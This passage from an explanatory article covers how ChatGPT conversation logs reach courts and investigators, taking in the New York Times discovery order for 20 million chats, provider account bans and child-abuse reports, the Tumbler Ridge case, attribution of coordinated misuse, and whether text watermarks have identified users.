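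According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and then 20 million. The smaller set is a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, from which OpenAI said it was removing names, passwords and other identifying details. OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from Times articles and hand over only the matching chats, but it says the Times refused. The search would have been log matching that started from newspaper articles, and it would have kept most users' conversations out of the case.

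Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Wang found that OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk, given a court order that restricted what the publishers could do with the records. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that it knew of no court ordering "wholesale production of personal information at this scale".

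OpenAI also argued that the publishers had conceded that at least 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant, according to the filing quoted in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. If that figure is right, at most 2,000 of the 20 million chats are relevant. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang questioned why OpenAI had spent time and money removing identifying details from the entire sample if it never meant to hand it over.

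The publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT wrote rather than who had asked for it, and only their outside lawyers and technical consultants would see the chats. Somebody could still recognise users from the facts they mentioned, as reporters did with AOL's search records. The sample should be safer than AOL's data because OpenAI selected conversations at random, so a user's chats are less likely to appear together.

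### What providers find for themselves

Providers act against far more users than governments ask about. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The number of people banned may be lower, because one person can open many accounts, and some may have been banned for using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve rather than for a crime.

OpenAI passes some of these findings to outside organisations. In the same six months, it made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, according to *Trust & transparency*. That is about 160 times the number of requests OpenAI received from governments. Someone who uploads illegal material is therefore much more likely to come to outside attention because the provider noticed the material than because an investigator traced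 a text to ChatGPT.

Finding a dangerous account doesn't necessarily prevent its owner from harming people. In February 2026, a shooter killed five students and an education assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter in June 2025 because of violent content, but a second account stayed active. Police identified the shooter after the attack. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia then sued OpenAI for negligence, and the chats became evidence of what the company had known.

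OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats sealed, partly on the basis of the Stored Communications Act. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on December 3. Corley ordered the chats unsealed on December 8, except for some identifying details and any practical guidance on making weapons or explosives.

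Organised misuse is harder to attribute because the people behind it may spread their work over many accounts. Suppose a provider notices 40 accounts being used to write political comments in the names of invented local residents, or 400 being used to collect training data for a rival model through systematic questions. Shared payment cards and IP addresses and nearly identical prompts could show that one group runs the accounts. But the accounts may have false names, and their traffic may pass through rented servers in another country. To identify the government or company the group works for, the provider would need further evidence, such as a payment from a known employee or a prompt that mentions the client.

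Outsiders can check only part of such a finding. Researchers could look for the published comments and test whether the invented residents exist. When the output was used as training data, there may be no published text, so they would have to trust the provider on nearly everything. The payment details, IP addresses and prompts are the strongest evidence, but publishing them would expose personal data and show the operators how they were identified. A provider could let an independent examiner inspect the records, which would be particularly useful when it accuses a competitor.

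### Has a watermark identified anyone?

None of these cases depended on a text watermark, partly because of timing. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and OpenAI in October, after investigators had obtained or sought the chats in every criminal case described above.

A watermark that identified only the model would not have helped in the Maine case, because the suspect had already told the agent that the text came from ChatGPT. If OpenAI had embedded an account identifier in ChatGPT's text, investigators might have traced the pasted poem to the account without searching other people's chats, provided the excerpt was long enough. They would still have needed OpenAI's customer records to match the identifier to a name. The Sherlock Holmes prompt could not have carried a watermark, because the suspect wrote it.

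The lack of a public example is weak evidence about what investigators are doing now. The Maine warrant was sealed at first, and Pfefferkorn notes that similar warrants may still be secret. Anthropic offers its detector to law enforcement in a private preview, so investigators could be using it in a case that has not yet reached open court.
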